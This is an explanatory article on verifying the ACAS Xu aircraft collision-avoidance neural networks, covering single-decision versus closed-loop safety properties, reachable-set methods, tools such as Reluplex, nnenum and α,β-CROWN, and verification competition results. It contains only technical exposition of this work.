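# Closed-loop verification of the ACAS Xu neural networks: what comparisons of verification tools have found

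## The ACAS Xu networks and the two ways to verify them

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace TCAS, which warns the pilots of large passenger and cargo aircraft about dangerous traffic and tells them to climb or descend. The part of ACAS Xu discussed here tells the aircraft to turn left or right. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) describes collision avoidance as a last resort, for when airspace organization and air traffic control's separation services have already failed.

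In the mid-2010s, a group from Stanford University, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compressed the decision table of an early ACAS Xu prototype into neural networks. The networks are small, public and meant for a safety-critical job, and they became a standard test for neural network verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves as required on every input in some range. Most of that work checks one decision at a time. Checking whether two aircraft stay apart while the networks steer for a minute or more is a different and much harder problem.

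### From a cost table to 45 networks

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS by hand as a large set of rules. For ACAS X, they had a computer calculate the best action for every situation in advance and store the results in a table. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain the method using a simple grid, with relative altitude on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. The last column represents the moment of a possible collision. Its middle box, where both aircraft are at the same altitude, has a very high cost.

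The computation then moves back one column. For each box and each possible action, a model of aircraft motion gives the chance of reaching each box in the column just completed. The expected cost of the action is the average cost of those boxes, weighted by their chances, plus a small penalty if the action alerts the pilot. The action with the lowest expected cost becomes the entry for the box, and its cost becomes the cost of the box. The computation repeats this for each earlier column until the grid is full. For an early version of ACAS X with vertical advisories, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

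The procedure is dynamic programming, and the problem it solves is a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices whose outcomes are partly random. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update with rewards in place of costs:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state of the encounter, a is an action, and R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a near collision or an alert. T is the probability of arriving in state s′. The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ makes the repeated updates converge. The result, Q, is the score of each action in each state.

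Such a table is optimal on average, under its model of how aircraft move. This does not guarantee that aircraft obeying it never collide, because many avoided alerts can outweigh one rare collision in that average, so even a network that copied the table perfectly would need its own safety proof.

The table for ACAS Xu's turn commands was originally hundreds of gigabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the developers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up a little over 2 GB. Modern computers can hold that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The developers therefore wanted a version that would run on older certified equipment,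 and they judged that less than 120 MB would be small enough.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed using a neural network to compress the table. The network passes numbers through successive layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Only the weights and constants need to be stored, and this network had about 600,000 of them, which made it roughly a thousand times smaller than the table.

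The best and second-best actions often have nearly equal scores, so a network that fits the scores closely can still rank the actions in the wrong order. Trained with an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network reproduced only 72 to 74% of the table's turn commands. An asymmetric penalty, heavier for errors that might change the ranking, raised this to between 90 and 94%.

The single network was also 50 times slower than a table lookup. This was a problem because the system may have to evaluate several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each. Each decision needs only one of these networks, which eliminated the delay. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. This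 is reassuring about the average encounter, but the simulations checked only the encounters that were sampled.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verification algorithm of the same name and tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks, which verification researchers have used ever since. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units (the 2018 description has 45 units per layer) and five outputs. Each therefore has 13,305 weights and constants, and all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

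Katz and colleagues call the networks an early prototype, so verification results for them may not apply to the finished system. The European industry standard for that system, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020), appeared more than three years after Reluplex. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the prototype networks with the certified tables. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99% of the states that need no maneuver, but on only 57 to 70% of those that need a turn.

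Boniol and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning the narrow, intricate regions where turns begin. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the networks learned from a different table. The certified tables hold about 450 million states, compared with 120 million in the table described in 2018, and they have ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation where the networks have nine. Whatever the cause, neither a collision found with the networks nor a safety proof for them carries over to certified ACAS Xu.

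### What the networks read and command

Seven variables describe an encounter. The ranges below for the five continuous ones come from the networks' training, as given in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022).

| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
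| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time to loss of vertical separation | nine values |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five values |

The first five are inputs to every network, and the last two select the network. τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer separated in altitude, so at τ = 0 they fly at the same altitude. Katz and colleagues (2017) give its nine values as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Some later papers print a different list (Bak and Tran have 50 in place of 40), but the 2017 values are the ones to use. Each pairing of a τ value with one of the five previous advisories has its own network, for a total of 45. N₂,₃, for example, is the network for the second previous advisory, weak left, and the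 third value of τ, 5 seconds.

The five outputs are scores for the five advisories. Clear of conflict means no turn, weak left and weak right mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean a turn of 3 degrees per second. In these networks, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score. The two papers on the compression use the opposite sign, so the highest score is best.

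The system takes the previous advisory into account for consistency, since advisories that keep changing are hard to follow. This complicates verification because each advisory determines which network chooses the next one. Even when both aircraft stay at the same constant altitude, a proof has to cover five networks and the switching between them.

### The loop

The system is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the condition is ρ < 500 ft.

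ACAS Xu operates in a loop. In each round, the previous advisory and τ select one of the 45 networks. That network takes the five continuous inputs, which describe the two aircraft's current positions, headings and speeds, rescaled to the range used in training. The lowest of its five scores determines the new advisory. The ownship turns at the commanded rate for one control period while the intruder flies on, and the next round begins with the new advisory as the previous one. Bak and Tran use a control period of one second. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, use two seconds because they reasoned that more frequent changes of direction would make the flight path chatter and less frequent ones might cause crashes.

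The physical half of the loop, which control engineers call the plant, is a simple model of flight known as the Dubins model. An aircraft moves in a plane at constant speed v and can change only its heading, written χ here:

dx/dt = v · cos χ

dy/dt = v · sin χ

dχ/dt = u

The ownship's turn rate u is −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, with left turns positive. For an intruder that flies straight, u is 0. The model does not include wind, banking or a delay between command and turn.

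The equations use map coordinates, while the networks expect distance and angles as seen from the ownship. The conversion is:

ρ = √((x_int − x_own)² + (y_int − y_own)²)

θ = atan2(y_int − y_own, x_int − x_own) − χ_own

ψ = χ_int − χ_own

The function atan2 gives the direction of a point from its coordinates, and both angles must then be wrapped into the range from −π to π. Converting positions to distance and angles is a problem for many verification tools because they cannot handle square roots and inverse tangents directly. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues worked around this by expressing the conversion as additional differential equations, so that distance and angles evolve alongside the positions.

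In this model, a single command moves the ownship only slightly off its original line. In one second of turning at rate u (in radians per second) and speed v, the ownship moves sideways by v · (1 − cos u) / u, which is 13 ft for a strong turn at 500 ft/s. It has to hold that turn for about six seconds to get 500 ft away from the line.

### One decision and a whole flight

An open-loop property requires that, for every input in a given set, a single execution of one network produces an output that meets a given condition. The third of the ten open-loop properties that Katz and colleagues proposed concerns a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost exactly toward the ownship. The ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. The property requires that clear of conflict does not get the lowest score,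 so that the network commands some turn. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks on which they tested it.

If the aircraft fly on from such a state, they approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more from at most 1,800 ft apart, so they meet in under a second. In that time a strong turn shifts the ownship by only some 20 ft. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they pass within about 200 ft of each other whatever the network commands. The encounter is then an NMAC even though the property holds and the network has responded correctly. The decisions that could have prevented it came many seconds earlier, in states the property does not cover. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this kind "only sanity checks". That seems fair, because checking them can reveal that a network has learned something wrong but can't show that it will avoid collisions.

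A closed-loop property is a condition on the whole flight. For every starting state in a given set, the aircraft must not be in an NMAC at any later time up to some limit. In the same head-on geometry, with the aircraft 60,000 ft apart at equal altitude and each flying at 500 ft/s, they would meet after a minute. With a control period of one second, the networks make 60 decisions before then. The closed-loop property requires those 60 decisions, taken together, to keep the aircraft at least 500 ft apart.

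A network can satisfy the requirement "always command a turn" at all 60 decisions and the ownship can still meet the intruder on schedule. Suppose the network commands strong left for one second, strong right for two, and strong left for one, then repeats. Every four seconds the ownship is back on its original line with its original heading, and it never strays more than about 26 ft from that line.

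The zigzag is an invented example, but the actual networks also fail in closed loop. Bak and Tran found flights that end in an NMAC even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every command and an intruder that only flies straight. In one, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

### Reachable sets and the three possible verdicts

Verification tools check a closed-loop property using sets of states, because there are infinitely many starting states and they can't all be tried individually. The tools take the set of all permitted starting states and compute the set of all states the system can be in after one control period, then after two, and so on. If none of these reachable sets overlaps the NMAC zone, no flight from any of the starting states ends in an NMAC, which proves the property.

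Exact reachable sets soon become unmanageable. If the starting states straddle a boundary between two advisories, part of the set turns left and part turns right, and each part can split again a second later. With five advisories and 60 decisions there are up to 5⁶⁰ possible command sequences, about 10⁴². The networks add more cases, because each of the 300 ReLU units may pass its value on or output zero. The sines and cosines in the equations of motion also curve the sets, so simple shapes can't represent them exactly.

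Most closed-loop tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true reachable set and usually some unreachable states. Boxes are the crudest choice. Star sets, which describe a region by a center, some directions and linear constraints, fit more tightly. The extra states don't invalidate a safety proof, because if the larger set stays clear of the NMAC zone, the true set does too. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, the real system is then safe provided that the aircraft move as the model assumes.

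An overlap with the NMAC zone, however, does not prove the system unsafe. Suppose the ownship flies at 500 ft/s toward an intruder, and the network commands a strong left turn for some of the starting states and a strong right turn for the others. Ten seconds later the ownship is nearly 1,300 ft to the left or right of its original line. A tool that covers both possibilities with one convex set, a shape without gaps or dents, also covers everything in between, including the spot straight ahead where the intruder is. The computed set then overlaps the NMAC zone although no actual flight goes there. The errors also accumulate, since each enlarged set is the starting point for the next step. Bak and Tran likewise object to using over-approximation to find collisions, because the counterexamples it yields need not correspond to real ones.

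A verification attempt can therefore end in three ways. The property is proved if an over-approximation of every reachable set avoids the NMAC zone. It is refuted if someone finds a starting state from which the flight, replayed step by step with the actual networks, enters the zone. Otherwise the result is unknown, whether because the computed sets touched the zone or because the tool ran out of time or memory.

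A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always eventually reaches a verdict, with a proof or a real counterexample. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is both sound and complete for open-loop properties. The tool searches for an input that violates the property. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds, and SAT means that the property fails. In practice the tool also returned TIMEOUT, because even a complete method can take too long to finish. The soundness proof covers the algorithm, but the program computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

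Closed-loop tools based on over-approximation are, at best, sound but not complete. A user who gets "unknown" can split the starting set into smaller pieces and try again, which usually tightens the computed sets but always takes more time. Two sound tools can return "proved" and "unknown" for the same encounter without contradicting each other, because one may have computed tighter sets or run for longer. But if one returns "proved" and the other "refuted", either one of the programs has an error or the two were not checking the same encounter under the same assumptions.

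## Checking single decisions, 2017 to 2026

Open-loop properties are hard to check because of the network's 300 ReLU units. Each unit can be active (passing its value on) or inactive (outputting zero), so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. For any one combination, the network is linear, and ordinary linear programming software can find a violating input or rule one out. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. Dedicated tools before theirs could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

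### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming. Given linear equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable, simplex searches for values that satisfy all of them. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds. It then moves one out-of-bounds variable back inside its bounds, adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold, and repeats. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change within its own bounds to help bring it back, the problem has no solution.

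To fit a network into this scheme, Katz and colleagues give every ReLU unit two variables, b for the value before the function and f for the value after it. Linear equations built from the network's weights and constants relate each b to the f values of the previous layer. The requirement that f = max(0, b) is not linear. Reluplex lets a pair violate it temporarily and repairs the pair later, much as simplex does with the bounds.

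The example is a toy network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y. The units have inputs b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and outputs f₁ and f₂, and y = f₁ + f₂. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The output y is below its lower bound, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation y = f₁ + f₂ no longer holds, so Reluplex raises f₁ to 0.5.
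3. The first unit is now inconsistent, since f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. The equation b₁ = x requires x = 0.5, and b₂ = −x then requires b₂ = −0.5. The second unit needs no repair, because max(0, −0.5) is 0, which is the value f₂ already has.

Every condition now holds, so the answer is yes, and x = 0.5 is an example. The algorithm did not have to check the active and inactive cases separately.

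On a large network, one repair can undo another, and the process might repeat the same repairs indefinitely. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit. When the count reaches five, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. The search must end because there are finitely many units to split.

Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. The equations imply bounds on each variable, and these tighten as the search goes on. If the lower bound on some b rises above zero, that unit must be active and needs no split. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often settled all the others. When the bounds contradict each other, the tool identifies which earlier split caused the contradiction and returns directly to it.

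Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSAT answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases but otherwise ran out of time, which suggests that Reluplex's advantage came from postponing the splits.

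### The ten properties and what Reluplex found

The table gives the ten properties as the appendix to the Reluplex paper defines them. (The summary table in the 2023 paper by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues has mistakes in properties 7 and 9.) Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Positive θ means the intruder is to the left. COC stands for clear of conflict, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

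| | Networks | Inputs | Required output | Reluplex result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 45 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | 36 (previous advisory not COC) | as in property 1 | COC score not the highest | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | 42 (all but N₁,₇, N₁,₈, N₁,₉) | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score not the lowest | 42 proved |
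| 4 | 42 (as in property 3) | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | COC score not the lowest | 42 proved |
| 5 | N₁,₁ | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | strong right lowest | proved |
| 6 | N₁,₁ | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ 0.7 to π or −π to −0.7; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | COC lowest | proved |
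| 7 | N₁,₉ | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ and ψ −π to π; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | neither strong turn lowest | timeout |
| 8 | N₂,₉ | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; v_own and v_int 600 to 1,200 | weak left or COC lowest | refuted |
| 9 | N₃,₃ | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | strong left lowest | proved |
| 10 | N₄,₅ | ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 900 to 1,200; v_int 600 to 1,200 | COC lowest | proved |

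That makes 171 queries. Reluplex finished 166 of them in about 877,000 seconds, a little over ten days. On average, property 4 took about 5 minutes per network, property 3 took about 11 minutes, and property 1 took 2.7 hours per proof. Property 6, checked on a single network, took 50 hours. The size of the input region probably explains much of the difference. Properties 3 and 4 cover a small part of the possible encounters, while property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, covers all of them.

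The search tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations of unit states. For property 8, it nested at most 69 splits in a network of 300 units, and the other properties needed fewer nested splits on average.

Only Property 8 exposed a fault. It covers cases where the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, the two aircraft are flying in nearly the same direction, they will remain separated in altitude for another 100 seconds, and the previous advisory was weak left. The network should then advise either continuing the weak left turn or ending it. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advises neither. The lookup table gives a different advisory for that input, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

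Katz and colleagues judged the behavior behind the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The property rules out COC as the worst choice when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away. But the networks strongly prefer to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn command they may go on turning even with the intruder that far off. The violations, which took almost 23 hours of computing to find, therefore showed a mistake in the specification rather than in the networks.

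They also tested whether small changes to the inputs can change the advisory. A network is δ-locally robust at a given input if changing each input value by up to δ never changes the advisory. They tried five values of δ between 0.01 and 0.1 at each of five arbitrary inputs to one network. The network was robust at three of the inputs even for a δ of 0.1, although one of those proofs took four hours. At the other two, it was robust for a δ of 0.025 but not 0.05.

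### What a proved property leaves open

Some of the ten properties do not constrain the advisory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that property 1 limits the raw score for COC, while the advisory depends on which of the five scores is lowest. Suppose COC scores 1,400 and weak left scores 200. The property holds, even though the ownship turns away from an intruder more than ten miles off. If COC scores 1,600 and everything else scores 2,000, the property fails, even though the network correctly selects COC.

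Property 4 does constrain the advisory, and Reluplex proved it on all 42 networks. It describes an overtaking encounter: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft directly ahead, flying in the same direction but more slowly. The network must not choose COC, so it has to command a turn. At the highest closing speeds, the aircraft can no longer stay 500 ft apart, as in the head-on encounter of property 3. At lower closing speeds, the outcome depends on later commands.

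Suppose both aircraft are at the same altitude, with the intruder directly ahead and 1,800 ft away. The ownship flies at 1,000 ft/s and the intruder at 800 ft/s, so the gap closes at only 200 ft/s, which leaves time to avoid a collision. If the network commands a strong left turn throughout, the aircraft stay at least about 1,070 ft apart.

If the network gives the same first command from the same starting state but switches to COC after one second, the ownship turns by only 3 degrees before flying straight on. About seven and a half seconds later it passes 433 ft from the intruder, which is an NMAC. The first decision again satisfies property 4. The second decision is the harmful one, but property 4 does not apply to it. The property covers only states in which the two headings are exactly equal (ψ = 0), and the ownship has already turned.

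These flights are calculated with the Dubins model. The actual networks may well hold the turn, but a proof of property 4 does not show that they do. Katz and colleagues recognized this gap and suggested combining Reluplex with earlier work, which had identified safe regions for an ACAS X controller stored as a table, to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

A stricter open-loop specification would require the network to choose the same advisory as the lookup table everywhere. This would cover every decision, not just ten hand-picked regions, and the counterexample to property 8 violates it too. The requirement is harder to state than it sounds because the table has entries only at grid points, so someone must first decide which advisory is correct for the inputs in between.

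### Faster methods

Later tools still split the problem into cases, but they compute bounds on the outputs for a whole region of inputs at once and split only where those bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds.

ReluVal, a tool from 2018, does this with symbolic interval analysis. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second. Ordinary interval arithmetic puts the first unit between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives an output between −1 and 2. But the output is just x. ReluVal carries the expressions 2x and x forward and subtracts them before putting in any numbers, so it gets the exact range, 0 to 1. The expressions stop being exact at units that could be either active or inactive. If the resulting bounds are too loose, ReluVal cuts the input region in half and tries each half separately.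 This suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but would be impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

Stanley Bak's tool nnenum passes star sets through the network one layer at a time. When a unit's value is positive in one part of a set and negative in another, nnenum can split the set where the value is zero. The unit is linear on each side, so both pieces are also star sets. If nnenum makes every such split, the pieces that reach the output layer together form the exact set of possible outputs. Splitting can produce a great many pieces, so nnenum first tries coarser over-approximations and splits sets only if these fail to prove the property. It is one of the few open-loop tools that researchers have also used in the closed loop.

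α,β-CROWN, whose developers are based mainly at the University of Illinois, encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input x ranges from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 it allows a value of 0.5 where the true value is 0, and this slack is the price of having a linear bound. By chaining the lines through all layers, the tool gets linear bounds on the outputs in terms of the inputs. It then adjusts the α values to make the bounds as tight as possible. If that is not enough, it branches, either by fixing a unit as active or inactive or by cutting the input region. The β in the name refers to extra terms that build each of these decisions about a unit into the bounds, so that the tool doesn't have to solve a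 new linear program for every branch. All of this runs well on graphics processors, which can work on many branches at once.

### ACAS Xu in the yearly competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared such tools every year since 2020. The organizers run all entries on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a counterexample, which the organizers confirm by running the network on it.

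The ACAS Xu benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) has 186 instances. It applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, including those that Katz and colleagues left out, and properties 5 to 10 to one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per instance. The last column of the table shows the time each tool took on the first instance, apparently property 1 on network N₁,₁.

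| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 186 | Wrong answers | First instance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 18.1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 8.5 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 185 | 0 | 13.2 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 183 | 0 | 15.9 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 161 | 1 | 3.0 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 110 | 0 | not solved |

Much of the time in the last column is start-up, which takes about 6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and about 1 second for nnenum. So a property that took Reluplex 2.7 hours on average now takes a second or two. Some of that gain comes from hardware (nnenum had 64 processor cores), but a speedup of several thousand times must come mostly from better algorithms. Speed still varies between networks. nnenum usually proved property 1 in under 4 seconds, but on at least two networks it needed more than a minute.

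SobolBox gave the one wrong answer. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if those extremes do not violate it. It can therefore miss a violation that lies between the samples. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV gave no wrong answers but left 76 instances unsolved.

Kaulen and colleagues identify the instances only by number. The instances seem to be ordered by property, then by network. If so, properties 3 and 4 both fail only on networks N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉. Katz and colleagues had excluded these three networks, presumably because COC is a sensible choice when the aircraft will stay separated in altitude for another minute or more.

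Under the same interpretation, the 2025 tools settled everything Reluplex had left open. They showed that Property 1 holds on all 45 networks and that Property 7 is false, because N₁,₉ sometimes commands a strong turn even when vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds, nearly all of it start-up time, and nnenum took 33 seconds.

The 2017 and 2025 results also seem to contradict each other in one case, property 2. Katz and colleagues tested it on 36 networks, and Reluplex proved it for one and reported violations on the other 35. The 2025 results list it as proved for at least two of the 36, so at least one of the reported violations is doubtful. Rounding errors in Reluplex or a small difference in how the two teams encoded the property could explain the discrepancy.

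Three tools built on different principles agree on all 186 instances, which is good evidence that the verdicts are right but weaker evidence that the tools are free of errors. The 2025 competition also included SoundnessBench, a set of properties that are all false by construction, with counterexamples that are hard to find. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA 18.

### The 2026 competition

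*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers the competition whose results the organizers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. The competition kept the same 186 ACAS Xu instances, and all 13 tools entered that benchmark. α,β-CROWN came first overall, as it had in 2025. It also came first in 2024, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024). A new entrant, vibecheck, came second in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

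The overall ranking is a poor guide to performance on ACAS Xu, because it adds up the scores from all benchmarks, many of which involve large image networks. In 2025, nnenum solved every ACAS Xu instance and was usually the fastest sound tool on them, but it came sixth of seven overall. It came eleventh in 2026, when it entered only about half of the benchmarks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement each other and that none consistently dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and a rival called PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

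In 2026 the organizers changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct if one tool proved the exact property and another found an input that violated only the slightly relaxed version. In 2025 the organizers scored everything twice, with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and the ACAS Xu scores were the same. Under the 2026 rule, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

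Three tools got perfect scores on the original benchmark in 2025, so it hardly separates the best tools any more. Competitors have responded by making it harder. Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that could be either active or inactive. The 2025 competition included a set of such networks, derived from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of that set and nnenum 11%.

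Ladner and colleagues also list two new ACAS Xu benchmarks of 50 instances each, named "isomorphic" and "monotonic". Both require version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for writing properties. Version 2.0 allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks or several executions of the same network, whereas the old version could only relate a network's inputs to its outputs in a single execution. In principle, a property could now cover two or three successive ACAS Xu decisions and the aircraft's motion between them, but a full encounter would need dozens of decisions.

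## The first closed-loop proofs by dividing up the state space, 2019 to 2020

Katz and colleagues had suggested extending proofs about single decisions to whole flights by working out in which situations an advisory is safe, then proving that the network gives it only in those situations. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Michigan tried this in 2019 but failed, because the method required more precision than a trained network has. In the same year, two of the Stanford researchers tried a more laborious approach. They divided all possible encounters into millions of small cells and computed which cells an encounter could move to from each one.

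### Conditions on single decisions

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) studies VerticalCAS, an open-source system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend. It calls an intruder's position "safeable" for an advisory if the ownship, after following the advisory for one control period in the least favorable way allowed, can still avoid the intruder with the strongest climb or descent available. Requiring that the ownship can follow the advisory for the rest of the encounter without an NMAC would be too strict, because the system can change its advisory a second later.

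The network must choose a safeable advisory whenever one exists. This requirement covers one decision at a time, but it implies closed-loop safety. After the ownship follows a safeable advisory for one period, some strong command still avoids the intruder, so the next decision also has a safeable option. The same argument applies at every later step, so an encounter that starts in a safeable position never ends in an NMAC.

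Reluplex accepts only regions with straight edges, but constant vertical acceleration gives the unsafe region parabolic edges. Julian and colleagues replaced the curves with line segments, placed so that they never shrank the unsafe region, and cut the result into thin slices. They did this for each of 100 narrow ranges of climb rate. Reluplex solved the resulting 42,032 queries in 11 hours on nine processor threads and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In about two-thirds of those, the network's advisory was "clear of conflict".

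Straightening the edges did not cause the counterexamples. In separate runs, Julian and colleagues varied the segment length from an eighth of a second to two seconds and drew the segments on either side of the curve, and every run gave 1,476 counterexamples.

Many counterexamples came from the requirement itself. Suppose climbing avoids the intruder only if the intruder is below a certain relative altitude, and descending only if it is above that altitude. The network must switch from one command to the other at exactly that altitude. Since the network only approximates a table, its switch will be slightly off, and every input between the two altitudes violates the requirement. Julian and colleagues concluded that no network could meet this requirement everywhere, and proposed exempting positions for which fewer than two advisories are safeable.

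The 3,957 counterexamples do not all represent collisions, either. The networks have no input for how fast the aircraft close horizontally, so the conditions assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation. Most real intruders would fly past. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* returns to checking single decisions, but only in critical states, where the choice of action determines whether the aircraft will be safe later.

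### HorizontalCAS and its cells

The ACAS X systems still under development were not all public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modeled on early ACAS Xu. It has the same five turn advisories but fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. That leaves the networks with three inputs, two for the intruder's position and one for its relative heading. There are 40 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and eight values of τ, and each has five hidden layers of 25 units. Together they agree with the HorizontalCAS table on 97.9% of its states.

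The networks take the intruder's position as x and y, its distances ahead of the ownship and to the side, whereas the ACAS Xu networks take a distance ρ and an angle θ. Julian and Kochenderfer made this change for the proof, because using ρ and θ makes the bounds on where the aircraft can be a second later much looser.

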